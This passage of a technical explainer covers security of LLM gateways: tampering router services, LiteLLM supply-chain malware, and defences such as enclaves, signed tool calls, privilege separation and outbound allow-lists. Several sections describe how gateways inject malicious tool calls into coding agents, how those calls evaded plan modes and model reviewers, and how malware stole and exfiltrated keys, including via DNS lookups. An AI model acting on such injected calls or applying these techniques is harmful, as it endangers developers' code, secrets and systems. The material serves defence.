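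The results apply to cheap and free services. Most of the services came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source programs accounted for most of the free ones, and the researchers excluded gateways that companies run for their own staff. The tampering rate of roughly 2% therefore doesn't show how common tampering is among companies' own gateways or large managed services.

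Even an honest router service may send requests to a dishonest one. A reseller can buy access from a second company, which buys it from a third, and each company in the chain can read and change the traffic. The customer sees only the first company, but another one in the chain may have used a planted credential.

To see how such chains form, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in messaging groups that router operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers also set up weakly protected decoy gateways across 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Other people added the decoys to their own chains and sent about two billion tokens through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions.

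The users in those sessions probably did not know that their work was passing through a stranger's server. In 401 of the 440 sessions, Codex ran commands without asking for approval. A malicious operator in the researchers' position could have changed a command and had it run immediately.

### What coding agents did with altered answers

Liu and colleagues also checked four agent programs and found that none verified where a tool call came from. Altered calls nearly always arrived in a valid format, but the researchers did not measure how many the agents would execute. Fu and colleagues measured this by following altered answers through to the agent's actions.

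They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. To keep the comparison fair, they recorded the model's answers during a normal session and replayed them, inserting one malicious tool call at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, leaking private data and introducing compromised software. They tried every call on every task, which gave 1,200 runs for each configuration.

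None of the four agents blocked any of the injected calls in any of the ten configurations tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to only read files, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the injected call did not come from the model. In some other configurations, a model reviewed risky actions, but the review requests passed through the same gateway. Obsidian Security's researchers had exploited the same weakness.

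The study left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval, so it provides little evidence about how these attacks would fare against an attentive developer. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a tool for checking database queries, when it downloaded and ran a script from an outside server. A developer who saw that request might well have refused it, but a small edit to a relevant file would be much harder to spot.

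Developers could not count on noticing an attack from the quality of the work. With Claude Code and the simplest kind of injection, the task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point for two models and by about seven for two others. The test used only three tasks, so the difference between the models may not mean much.

The researchers then added checks on the developer's side. A list of approved web domains and packages stopped 31 to 44% of the injected calls. A separate model, which they reached directly instead of through the gateway, stopped 39 to 64%, depending on the model and how well the injection was disguised. Between 9 and 53% of the calls these checks blocked were harmless.

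Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar list, which blocked every injected call in their main benchmark. This is probably because the benchmark consisted of altered downloads and package installations, which such a list is designed to catch. About 30% of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls created or edited files instead, and many of these would involve no new domain or package. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* also reports that every injected call got past the list in a second benchmark, where the attacker knew about it. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to what a developer can expect.

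### How attested hardware protects the traffic

Checks on the developer's machine rely on guesses about whether a command is harmful. A more direct approach is to stop the gateway's operator from reading or changing the traffic. AEGIS, a research prototype by Xie and colleagues, does this with an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

An enclave can produce an attestation, a cryptographic statement by the hardware about which program it is running. The statement identifies the program by a fingerprint calculated from its code. AEGIS uses it as follows:

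1. The operator publishes the source code of the program that will run in the enclave, along with instructions for building it. The operator also signs the fingerprint and records it in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.
2. The client reviews the code, perhaps with the help of a coding agent, and builds the program. If the fingerprint matches the published one, the client saves it.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's computer sends the enclave a random number. The hardware returns a signed attestation containing the running program's fingerprint, the random number and the fingerprint of the certificate that secures the connection.
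4. The client's program checks that the signature belongs to genuine enclave hardware, that debugging is off and that the program's fingerprint is the saved one. The random number shows that the attestation is new, and the certificate shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.
5. If every check succeeds, the client sends its virtual key and prompt. The enclave passes the prompt to the provider unchanged and returns the answer unchanged.

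The rest of the gateway runs outside the enclave, under the operator's control. It checks the virtual key, chooses an account, supplies the provider key and records usage. It can choose only from destinations built into the enclave's program, so the operator cannot redirect a prompt to another server.

A LiteLLM flaw from August 2026 is another reason to limit a gateway to fixed destinations. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, any user with a valid key could make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

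Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary gateway and on AEGIS. They changed a command in an answer, replaced a software package with a malicious lookalike, made changes only when a trigger appeared, and copied secrets from requests. All four worked on the ordinary gateway. They failed on AEGIS because each attack requires readable text, and the AEGIS design gives the operator only encrypted data.

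The operator can still refuse to serve a request, and can see its size, timing, provider and token count. Earlier research showed that when an answer is streamed, an observer can estimate the length of each token from the sizes of the encrypted pieces and reconstruct some of the text. A gateway operator is well placed to do this because it has plenty of traffic to learn from. Padding the pieces to hide their sizes would help, but AEGIS does not yet pad them.

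AEGIS adds little delay. The median was 5.7 milliseconds for a small request, of which 3.7 would have occurred with the same program running outside an enclave. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes, which a request containing images might reach. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Calls to real providers took about a second, so few users would notice the difference.

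The prototype runs on Amazon's enclave platform, so its users have to trust Amazon's hardware and the service that signs its attestations. Researchers have extracted secrets from other makers' enclaves, and the AEGIS tests did not cover such attacks.

### Answers signed by the provider

A provider could instead sign its answers, so that the client can detect any change made on the way. Email already has a similar system called DKIM, in which the sender's mail service signs each message and the recipient's service checks the signature. Luo and colleagues built a version for models' tool calls, named sign-c. For each answer, the provider signs

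b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request and c is the set of tool calls, together with the model's reason for stopping. The function κ puts the content into a standard form and H calculates its fingerprint. Before the agent acts, a program on the developer's computer repeats the calculation on what it received and rejects the answer if the result doesn't match. Including the session and turn stops a gateway from reusing an old signed answer.

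The standard form is necessary because honest gateways often reorder fields or change spacing. If the provider signed the exact bytes, these harmless changes would make genuine answers fail the check.

A dishonest gateway might remove the signature, so the client has to know in advance that the provider signs its answers and get the provider's public key from a source the gateway doesn't control. The client can then treat a missing signature as a failure. That leaves the gateway able only to withhold the answer, which the user would notice.

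In tests, sign-c rejected every altered answer and accepted all 694 genuine answers in one large set of tasks. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not streamed answers that a gateway reassembles or answers that it translates between providers' formats. LiteLLM routinely translates answers this way, so it is unclear how often sign-c would reject genuine answers that pass through it.

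No major provider is known to offer signed tool calls. Liu and colleagues knew of none in April 2026, and Luo and colleagues reported the same in May. For their tests, Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves on a gateway in front of the models. The October version of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still describes provider signing as not yet available, but it relies on the April paper for this.

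| | AEGIS | Signed tool calls (sign-c) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can read the text | No, but can see sizes and timing | Yes, unless the optional encryption is on |
| Altered tool calls | Operator cannot make them | Client rejects them |
| Altered explanations | Operator cannot make them | Signature does not cover them |
| Who has to take part | Gateway operator and client | Provider and client |
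| Median added time | 5.7 ms for a small request | 3.0 ms, including encryption |
| Status | Research prototype | Research prototype; no known provider offers it |

A company can adopt AEGIS without waiting for providers, and it protects secrets in prompts as well as the agent's commands. Signing alone doesn't protect those secrets, because the gateway reads them before the provider receives the request. But signing requires much less trust in the gateway, since the client doesn't need to know what program the gateway runs. The two times in the table come from different machines and workloads, so they show only that both delays are small.

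### When the gateway has to inspect the text

A guardrail can check only text it can read. With AEGIS, only the enclave has the readable text, which it passes on without inspecting. A guardrail in the operator's part of the gateway would receive encrypted data, so it could not find a credit card number or block a harmful answer. Encrypting everything from the application to the provider would cause the same problem, and would also hide the model's name, which the gateway needs to choose a provider.

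Signatures without encryption interfere less with inspection, because the guardrail can still read an answer and block it. Because sign-c leaves explanations unsigned, the guardrail can also mask personal data in them, but a dishonest gateway can rewrite them just as freely. If the guardrail edits a tool call, even to remove something dangerous, the client rejects the call.

One way around the conflict is to run the guardrail on the user's computer or in the application, before the text is encrypted. The company then has to install and maintain it everywhere, and loses the single check that covers every application.

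Running the guardrail inside the enclave would preserve that single check and keep the text from the operator. But it would make the enclave's program larger and harder to review, and clients would have to verify a new fingerprint each time the guardrail changed. A guardrail that relies on an outside service would still have to send the text out of the enclave.

Guan proposes signed receipts for approved changes. The provider signs the original answer, and a guardrail that removes personal data signs a receipt linking the original to the edited version. The client can then distinguish edits by a guardrail it trusts from edits by anyone else. The receipt does not show that the edit was correct or necessary. It also covers only complete answers, so an agent that acts on the first part of a streamed answer may run a command before the client can verify the edit.

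The conflict is less serious for many companies, because a company that runs its own gateway does not usually need to hide prompts from itself. It can run guardrails there and require attestation or signatures from any outside router service that handles the requests afterwards. However, its own gateway still holds readable text, which a malicious release could access.

### When the official program is malicious

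Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If a gateway running in an enclave had installed the malicious LiteLLM version that the project's pipeline signed in October, the hardware would have correctly reported that version's fingerprint. A client that accepted every official release would have sent its prompts to the malware.

AEGIS clients are supposed to build the program from source, which would probably have exposed that release. The source code LiteLLM published for the version did not contain the attacker's files, so a client's own build would have had a different fingerprint. AEGIS also lets clients skip the rebuild and accept any new fingerprint signed with a key they already trust. That shortcut would not have helped in October, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that signed releases.

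If an attacker puts malware in the published source code, the rebuilt program will still match, and only a careful review can catch it. AEGIS makes such a review practical by keeping the enclave's core program to 851 lines. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, though deliberately hidden faults may be harder to find. The most similar gateway the researchers found does more inside its enclave and has over eight times as much code to review.

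AEGIS would also have failed to protect much of what the October attacker wanted. The provider keys are stored outside the enclave, and the operator's software can read the virtual keys too. A malicious release of that software could steal both without reading any prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the provider keys so that only the enclave can use them, but have not built this.

Provider signatures protect commands better in this situation. The signing key stays with the provider, so malicious code in the gateway, even code that arrived in an official release, could not forge a valid signature for an altered tool call. The malicious code could still steal the gateway's keys.

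Both methods also rely on a checking program on the user's computer, which has to be installed and updated like any other software. Malicious code on that computer could disable the check or steal credentials directly. The March attack reached developers' laptops and build machines through a package installed on them, so verifying a remote gateway would not have stopped it.

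## Isolating the gateway and limiting its privileges

An operator who cannot rule out a malicious release can still limit what the release could access. Isolation prevents an attacker who controls one part of a system from reaching the other parts. Least privilege gives each part only the access its task requires, so the attacker can do little with the parts they do reach. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described least privilege as a design principle for computer systems in 1975.

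A system can be isolated without having limited privileges. Jensen and Wang found that LiteLLM's Agent Platform, a separate service from the release pipeline, held the GitHub login of the organisation's owner. The October attacker could use that login to change the pipeline from outside, so the separation gave no protection.

A custom guardrail in LiteLLM, by contrast, needs only the text of a request. Even if its author gives it nothing else, it runs inside the gateway's process, where malicious code can read the gateway's memory and environment variables. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz used custom guardrails to run code on the server with root privileges. LiteLLM has since fixed the flaw.

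### A gateway in four parts

A gateway can be split so that the code that reads untrusted text never has access to the keys. Take the support assistant that summarises customers' letters. In a four-part design, its request would go as follows:

1. The forwarder receives the letter and checks the application's virtual key.
2. It sends the text, without any key, to an inspection service. The service replies with a verdict, which may be to allow the text, block it or mask certain passages.
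3. The forwarder applies the verdict, attaches the provider key and sends the request to the provider. The answer goes through the same inspection on its way back.
4. The forwarder adds a record to a log store, which accepts new entries but does not let the forwarder read or erase old ones.

The fourth part is an administration interface, where staff issue virtual keys and set the rules. It is on a separate network that applications and the public cannot reach.

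For masking, the inspection service should return the positions of the passages to hide, and the forwarder should make the edits. If the service returned rewritten text, an attacker who controlled it could change a prompt or an agent's tool calls.

| Part | What it can access | What an attacker who controls it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection service | Text of current prompts and answers | Copies of that text, and the power to approve or block anything |
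| Forwarder | Provider keys, incoming virtual keys, current prompts and answers | Use of the provider keys within their limits, and the power to read and change traffic |
| Administration interface | Virtual keys, budgets and guardrail rules | New virtual keys, higher budgets and weaker rules |
| Log store | Past usage, and past text if the operator keeps it | The history, including any secrets logged by mistake |

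The forwarder is still a valuable target because some component has to hold the provider key and the readable request at the same time. But it can be much smaller than a complete gateway, because the custom Python and the file parsing move to the inspection service, where a flaw would expose text but no keys.

Some LiteLLM operators already use part of this design. A guardrail that runs as an outside service, such as Fiddler's, receives the text but does not need the provider key. This exposes the text to another company, which an operator can avoid by running the inspection service itself.

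### Keeping the administration interface apart

LiteLLM normally runs its administrative functions and its model calls on the same server, so an operator who exposes one to the internet may expose both. When Wiz's researchers scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM installations, about 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no key, so anyone could administer them. According to Shriki, LiteLLM by default gave every caller administrator rights if the operator had not configured authentication.

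A separate network would have kept strangers out of all 295, even with the default key in place. The interface still needs its own login, because an employee or an intruder already inside the company's network could otherwise get in.

The design also has to prevent someone with access to an administrator's account from obtaining the provider keys. LiteLLM lets administrators create routes that forward requests to other addresses, which it does not check. Wiz's researchers found that an attacker with administrator access could use such a route to steal the server's cloud credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability, so the technique still works. An attacker who could change where the forwarder sends requests might similarly make it send one, with the provider key attached, to their own server. The permitted destinations should therefore be fixed in the forwarder's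 own configuration, where the administration interface cannot change them.

### Containers, root rights and the cluster

Running the parts as separate processes on one machine gives weak isolation. On Linux, a process can usually read the environment variables of any other process running under the same account. Separate accounts prevent this, and containers go further by giving each part its own view of the file system and network.

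Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious kernel flaw can let an attacker move from one container to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Application Container Security Guide* (2017) recommends that each machine run only containers with the same purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats. By that standard, an inspection service that processes strangers' text should not share a machine with the forwarder.

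Running a gateway without root gives only limited protection against credential theft. An ordinary account cannot read other users' private files and has fewer ways to escape from a container, but a program can always read its own environment variables, which often include the keys. TecnoAndroid lists LiteLLM's non-root container image among those that carried the October malware.

Restricting the gateway's access to the cluster matters more. Kubernetes places a service-account token, which is a login for the cluster's control system, inside every container unless an operator turns this off. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that the March malware tried to take over the cluster when it found such a token.

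In a cluster that uses Kubernetes' standard permission system, the default token can read almost nothing, so the takeover could succeed only with a token that someone had given broad rights. Trend Micro knew of no confirmed case in which it worked.

The simplest defence is to give the gateway no Kubernetes token, because a program that only forwards requests to model providers does not need to control the cluster. If it does need one, permission to list secrets also lets it read their contents, and permission to start containers can give it indirect access to secrets in the same namespace, according to Kubernetes' guidance.

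Kubernetes can also refuse to start privileged containers, but it applies this rule separately to each namespace. The March malware tried to start its containers in the namespace reserved for Kubernetes system software, so a strict rule for the gateway's namespace would not have stopped it. Operators often exempt the system namespace from the rule because some system software needs those privileges.

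Access to the cloud's metadata service also needs to be restricted. AWS's newer version of the service requires callers to request a session token first, and AWS advises customers to turn off the old version. But the March malware could use both versions. Customers can also limit how many network hops a reply may travel, which can keep ordinary containers from reaching the service.

### What a secrets manager adds

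A secrets manager, such as AWS Secrets Manager or HashiCorp Vault, stores keys and passwords and gives them to programs that prove their identity. Without one, operators often keep provider keys in plain text files named ".env". The March malware searched up to six levels of folders for these files, according to Trend Micro.

A secrets manager lets an operator replace a key in one place and see which program fetched it, but a thief can use it too. If the March malware found AWS credentials in the environment, it requested a list of the secrets stored in AWS Secrets Manager and then their contents. It also collected logins for Vault. The attackers would have gotten more from a gateway whose login could read every secret in the company's account than from one that kept its keys in a text file.

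The gateway's login should therefore let it fetch only the secrets it needs, by name, and should not let it list the others. The March malware depended on that list, so it would not have known which names to request. An attacker who studied the gateway's configuration could still find the provider key's name and use the gateway's login to fetch the key.

The forwarder also has to store the key after fetching it. Keeping it only in memory would probably have hidden it from the March malware, which searched files and environment variables. This is a modest obstacle, though, because the same group had already taken secrets from the memory of build machines in the Trivy attack.

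### Credentials that expire

A stolen credential is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly. AWS can issue temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, usually one hour by default. A gateway that calls models through Bedrock can use these instead of storing a permanent key.

The October attack suggests how short a credential's lifetime must be. The attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials after four and a half hours, which Help Net Security counts from the theft and Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, counts from the upload of the malicious release. On Martin's count, testing began at about 16:10 UTC. The last infected image was available until 14:20, so a credential copied from a server that installed it then would have been in the attacker's hands for less than two hours when testing began.

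A one-hour credential copied at that time would have expired under either account, while a 12-hour one would still have worked. But the malware ran again whenever Python started, so an infected server that restarted in the afternoon could have sent the attacker a fresh credential. Expiry limits the damage after the operator removes the malware, but until then the malware can keep collecting new credentials.

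Many model providers still issue keys that work until someone revokes them. The operator has to choose how often to replace these keys, and even monthly replacement would have left the October attacker with days or weeks of access.

### Limits on the provider keys

The forwarder must be able to use its provider keys, so an attacker who controls the forwarder can use them too. Limits on the keys cap the resulting damage but do not prevent it.

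The operator can start by restricting what each key permits. A key that can only request answers from two approved models cannot read stored files, create more keys or run the provider's most expensive model. Trend Micro notes that at some providers a stolen key also gives access to past conversations, which a narrower key might prevent. Giving each application its own key also helps, because the operator can revoke one without stopping the other applications. However, this only limits the damage from a compromised gateway if each application also has its own gateway, because an attacker who compromises a shared one can steal all the keys it holds.

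Cloud permissions should be limited in the same way. Help Net Security reports that in a few of the environments the October attacker entered, Wiz saw the attacker list the account's users, roles and access keys and look up its logging arrangements. All of those requests would have failed with a login that could only call two models on Bedrock, though the login would still have passed the attacker's test for access to models.

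Limiting where a credential works can matter as much as limiting what it can do. AWS customers can write a rule that accepts a credential only from their own network. A thief who copied the credential would then have to send requests through the infected gateway, which is slower, leaves traces in the victim's own records, and makes the access harder to resell.

Budgets cap the remaining loss only if the provider enforces them, because a thief with a provider key bypasses the gateway's spending limits. Some providers stop requests when a customer reaches a limit, while others only send a warning, which may come too late. AWS typically updates the spending figures behind its budget alerts every 8 to 12 hours. The attacker who supplied the reseller Jet Night ran up a bill of nearly a million dollars in under eight hours.

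That is a rate of about $125,000 an hour, which would exhaust an enforced daily limit of $5,000 in less than three minutes. The limit would save almost all of the money, but once the thief had used it up, the company's own application would stop working too. Most companies would accept that trade, and they would at least learn from the outage that something was wrong. Someone has to be available to revoke the key and issue another, because raising the limit to restore service would only give the thief more to spend.

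### Logs that an intruder cannot erase

The October attacker could delete the release pipeline's records because the stolen accounts controlled the GitHub organisation that held them. If LiteLLM had also sent each record to a store outside that organisation where those accounts could add entries but not delete them, investigators would still have had a copy.

Several storage services let an operator give the forwarder permission to write to the store but not to read or delete. Amazon's storage service also offers a retention lock whose strictest mode stops even the account owner from deleting a file before a set date. Without such a lock, an attacker who obtained the owner's login could erase the store.

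These measures protect log entries that already exist. An attacker who controls the forwarder can still write false entries or stop writing any. Comparing the log with the provider's usage records is useful because the forwarder cannot alter those records. If the provider billed for 50,000 requests and the log has 20,000, something used the key outside the normal route.

Withholding permission to read logs matters because they often contain secrets. In October, LiteLLM said it had seen cases of Claude Code putting a user's GitHub token in a response body, which a gateway that logs responses would then store (reported by Help Net Security). The October attacker got the owner's token another way, but the warning applies to anyone who keeps full responses.

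If a provider key or a customer's medical details end up in a store locked against erasure, the operator cannot delete them until the lock expires, though the key can be revoked. It is safer to lock only a short record of each request, containing the time, the virtual key's name, the model, the verdict and the cost. The operator can keep the full text in a separate store for a few days, or not at all. Investigators can then see who called which model, though not always what they asked.

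### Running the two attacks against the design

Nobody has tested the four-part design against either malicious release, but the published analyses are detailed enough to work out most of the result. Suppose that only the forwarder and the administration interface run LiteLLM. If the inspection service and log store also ran it, a malicious release would arrive in all four parts at once, and the attacker would not have to break through any boundary between them.

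In this hypothetical setup, the containers also run without root privileges, have no cluster token, and cannot change their own program files. The forwarder fetches its provider keys by name and keeps them in memory.

| Step | Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run when the gateway or Python starts | Both | Succeeds | The operator has installed the code as a normal program |
| Copy environment variables | Both | Succeeds, but finds no provider keys | The keys are only in memory |
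| Copy SSH keys and other personal logins | Both | Finds little or nothing | Nobody works inside these containers |
| Read provider keys from the gateway's database | October | Finds none | The secrets manager stores them |
| Take temporary cloud credentials | Both | Depends on the setup | A gateway that calls models through its cloud account needs some |
| List and copy everything in AWS Secrets Manager | March | Fails | The gateway's login cannot list secrets |
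| Copy the cluster's secrets and start privileged containers | March | Fails | There is no cluster token |
| Install a back door that survives a restart | March | Probably fails | Most containers lack the service manager it relied on |
| Send out data and fetch more code | Both | Succeeds | Only network rules can block this |

The design helps most against the March attack, whose malware was built to spread from one machine to a whole cluster. It would have confined that malware to the two parts that ran LiteLLM. It helps less against the October malware, because much of what that malware targeted was on the machine where it started.

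Both results depend on the particular code the attackers wrote. An attacker who expected this design could read the provider keys from the forwarder's memory, or request them from the secrets manager as the forwarder does. The attacker could also copy prompts in transit. The limits on scope, location and spending would still apply to the stolen keys, and the old logs, the cluster and the company's other secrets would remain out of reach.

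Separating a gateway's parts also does not protect machines that are not gateways, such as the build machines and developers' laptops that the March attack reached. Least privilege can help there too, for instance by keeping publishing tokens off the machines that run tests.

### When the inspection service is unavailable

Moving inspection out of the gateway adds a point of failure. If the inspection service crashes or takes too long, the forwarder must either send requests unchecked (failing open) or stop them (failing closed).

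A service that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the forwarder fails closed, every application behind it is down for those 43 minutes, on top of the forwarder's own outages. If it fails open, the applications keep working, but nothing stops a customer's bank details from reaching the provider during that time.

LiteLLM's incident reports show that dependence on another service can cause unintended outages. In April 2026, some gateways froze for 30 to 120 seconds when their database became unreachable, because LiteLLM was waiting for a database component to shut down. Kubernetes treated the servers as dead and killed them, turning a brief database fault into a complete gateway outage. In February, an access rule had failed closed by mistake. LiteLLM added a new Anthropic model to its list without updating the rule that allowed customers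 to use all of Anthropic's models, so for about three hours it rejected those customers' requests for the new model.

Failing open is also risky because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. To get a forbidden prompt through, they could flood the inspection service with long, slow requests until the forwarder stops waiting for a response. If the forwarder fails closed, the same flood would stop everyone's work, which is also harmful but much easier to notice. Neither setting helps if the attacker controls the inspection service, since they can keep it available and make it approve everything.

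Whether to fail open or closed can differ between applications. The assistant that handles customers' letters should probably fail closed, because staff can read the letters themselves for an hour and the company cannot take back personal data once it has sent it. An agent that runs commands should also fail closed if the guardrail checks its tool calls. A tool that suggests wording for public web pages could fail open, with unchecked text marked in the log for later scanning. Running two copies of the inspection service on different machines makes the choice arise less often, but requires a second server.

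Identity checks are different, because there is rarely a good reason to let them fail open. LiteLLM's connection for MCP, the standard that links models to outside tools, accepted both LiteLLM keys and login tokens for outside services such as GitHub. It treated any token that was not a valid LiteLLM key as one for an outside service and let the caller in. A made-up token therefore gave access to whatever tools the operator had opened to all users, which might include a company database. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers use it against its decoys, according to Shriki. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, and CISA has added it to its list of exploited flaws.

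## Restricting outbound connections

Limiting a gateway's privileges reduces what a malicious release can collect, but the release can still send out whatever it finds. An outbound allow-list is a network rule meant to prevent this by blocking all outgoing connections except those to named destinations.

A stolen key is useless to attackers until it reaches a machine they control. They usually cannot connect to the victim's machine to fetch it, because firewalls block most incoming connections and someone who publishes a malicious package does not know who will install it. The malware therefore has to make the connection itself, as it did in both LiteLLM attacks.

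An allow-list does not stop malware that can expose secrets without opening an outbound connection. In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub projects used, so that it printed build secrets in each project's own logs. Anyone could read the logs of a public project, so the malware did not have to send the secrets anywhere. Similarly, if attackers can reach a gateway from the internet, malicious code inside it could put the keys in a reply to their request, and firewalls generally let replies out. An allow-list therefore works best on a gateway that only the company's own applications can reach.

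An allow-list suits a gateway better than it suits most programs, because a gateway contacts the same few services all day and most of them appear in its configuration. According to LiteLLM, its gateway calls every model provider directly over HTTP, so each new provider usually adds only one or two names to the list.

### Ways to enforce the list

The simplest firewalls check a connection's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network, and its port, a number that distinguishes services on the same machine. This works well for a database with a fixed private address, but badly for model providers, whose addresses can change. Many online services also use a content delivery network, where thousands of unrelated sites share the same addresses, so a rule that permits one site may also permit an attacker's. Kubernetes' standard network policies have this limitation, and they have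 no effect if the cluster's network software does not support them.

Other firewalls check the domain name. At the start of an encrypted connection, a program normally sends the server's name unencrypted, and the firewall compares that name with its list. But malware can send a permitted name while connecting to a different machine. Some firewalls prevent this by looking up the name themselves and checking that its address matches the connection's destination.

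A filtering forward proxy makes outbound connections on the gateway's behalf. The gateway sends the proxy a hostname, and the proxy checks it against the list of allowed names, looks up the address and connects. Because the proxy looks up the address itself, malware that falsely gives an allowed name reaches only the genuine site. The operator also has to block every direct route to the internet, because malware can ignore a setting that tells programs to use the proxy.

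| Method | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IP address rule | Address and port | Which of several sites at a shared address the program wants |
| Domain name rule | The name the program states | A false name, unless the firewall also checks the address |
| Filtering intermediary | The name, which it looks up itself | The account, page and content |
| Filtering intermediary that decrypts | The whole request | Data that the malware has encrypted or disguised |

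Decrypting traffic allows much finer rules, such as permitting one GitHub project and blocking the rest. But the intermediary then holds readable prompts and provider keys, so it becomes as attractive a target as the gateway. An intermediary that checks only destination names is probably the better choice for a gateway with few destinations.

### Name lookups and the metadata address

A firewall that blocks every other connection but permits lookups of any domain name can still let stolen data out. To find a domain's IP address, a program queries a name server. If the name server does not have the answer, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain, which may belong to an attacker. The domain name in the query can contain stolen data. Names can be up to 253 characters long, so a provider key usually fits in one or two lookups. A gateway behind a filtering intermediary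 does not need to look up outside names.

The cloud metadata service, which gives machines their temporary credentials, needs a rule to stop malware from collecting more credentials there. Malware cannot use the service to send data to an attacker, because traffic to its address, normally 169.254.169.254, stays within the cloud provider's systems. Safety's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* lists queries to this address among the signs of the March attack. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) reports that the October malware also queried it, along with a second address that Amazon uses for containers.

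On AWS, security groups, the usual firewall rules, do not filter traffic to the metadata service or Amazon's DNS server, so an operator could write a strict allow-list and leave both open without realising it. AWS offers a separate firewall for DNS lookups, and customers can switch off the metadata service or block it with a rule on the machine. A gateway that calls Bedrock with temporary credentials may need the metadata service, in which case the operator has to rely on limiting what those credentials permit.

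### A policy for one gateway

Suppose the gateway behind the assistant that summarises customers' letters uses OpenAI and Anthropic, a Postgres database, and Datadog for logging. Its operator supplies the provider keys when the gateway starts and places it behind a filtering intermediary. The policy could look like this:

| Destination | Port | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediary's private IP address | 3128 | Firewall |
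| The database's private IP address | 5432 | Firewall |
| api.openai.com | 443 | Intermediary |
| api.anthropic.com | 443 | Intermediary |
| http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com | 443 | Intermediary |
| Anything else, including outside name lookups and the metadata addresses | Any | Blocked and recorded |

The rules give each hostname in full, without wildcards. The last rule covers the company's internal network as well as the internet, so malware in the gateway cannot reach other servers or the cluster's control system. Datadog's address varies by region, and an operator who keeps keys in a secrets manager would have to add that service.

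The allowlist deliberately omits GitHub. LiteLLM reads its model prices from a file in the project's GitHub repository and uses a local copy if that fails. In January 2026, a mistake in the file made installations use the local copy for about 20 minutes. According to LiteLLM, requests to models continued normally, and the mistake affected only cost tracking for models too new to be in the local copy. An operator can therefore block GitHub and get new prices with each upgrade, provided nobody relies on the gateway's budgets for a model it cannot yet price.

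The operator could start by recording the gateway's connections for a week, but would need to check the record against the configuration. The record would probably miss a fallback provider that the gateway did not use that week. If the gateway were already infected, the record would include the attacker's address.

Leaving a necessary destination off the list of allowed destinations can break more than the feature that uses it. In September 2026, a customer running LiteLLM 1.100.0 had repeated failures from a provider while Redis, a fast temporary store, was unreachable. A fault in LiteLLM then made its record of failed attempts grow until one process used 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's gateways repeatedly crashed. A firewall change was not the reported cause, but a bad one could cut off a provider and Redis together. Testing a new list on one copy of the gateway first is safer.

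### The two attacks against this policy

The security company StepSecurity found that both malicious versions in March contained the same code and sent data to models.litellm.cloud. The example policy would have blocked that transfer, the back door's requests to checkmarx.zone for more programs, and the malware's attempts to copy secrets from AWS Secrets Manager and the Kubernetes cluster.

The October malware sent its data to www.litellm.dev over an unencrypted connection. Every hour, it also read a file on raw.githubusercontent.com, which GitHub uses to serve individual files, to learn which domain to download further code from. The policy would have blocked each of these connections. OSV lists both destinations, and ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security found the same ones in a separate analysis of the package.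 The OSV page also includes an automated entry from Amazon, almost certainly wrong, which says a scan found no credential theft or remote code in version 1.107.0.

Looser rules would have given mixed results:

| Rule | March: data to models.litellm.cloud | October: data to www.litellm.dev | October: domain list on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example policy | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The example policy plus raw.githubusercontent.com | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
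| The example policy plus any name containing "litellm" | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Any destination on port 443 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

A rule that accepts any domain containing "litellm" would have allowed connections to both attackers' domains, since both contained that string. LiteLLM's real site is litellm.ai, and a rule that allowed only that domain would have blocked both imitations. BoostSecurity Labs thinks the March name was meant to blend into the network logs of companies that already used LiteLLM. A tired administrator might well approve such a name, but a rule requiring an exact match would reject it.

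Many companies let servers connect to any address, but only on port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses. That rule would have stopped the October theft only because the attacker used an unencrypted web connection, which normally uses port 80. The attacker could have got past the rule by encrypting the connection.

The GitHub exception is easy to add by accident, because LiteLLM's price list is on the same host as the attacker's file. With that exception, the October back door could have read its list of domains but not downloaded code from them. But the attacker could have put the code on GitHub too. Snyk reports that, elsewhere in its campaign, TeamPCP used GitHub repositories as drop points for controlling its malware.

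A block list, which permits everything except known malicious addresses, would have been little use at the start of either attack, because nobody had identified the addresses yet. Some commercial filters also block newly registered domains, and these might have blocked models.litellm.cloud, which the attackers had registered the day before.

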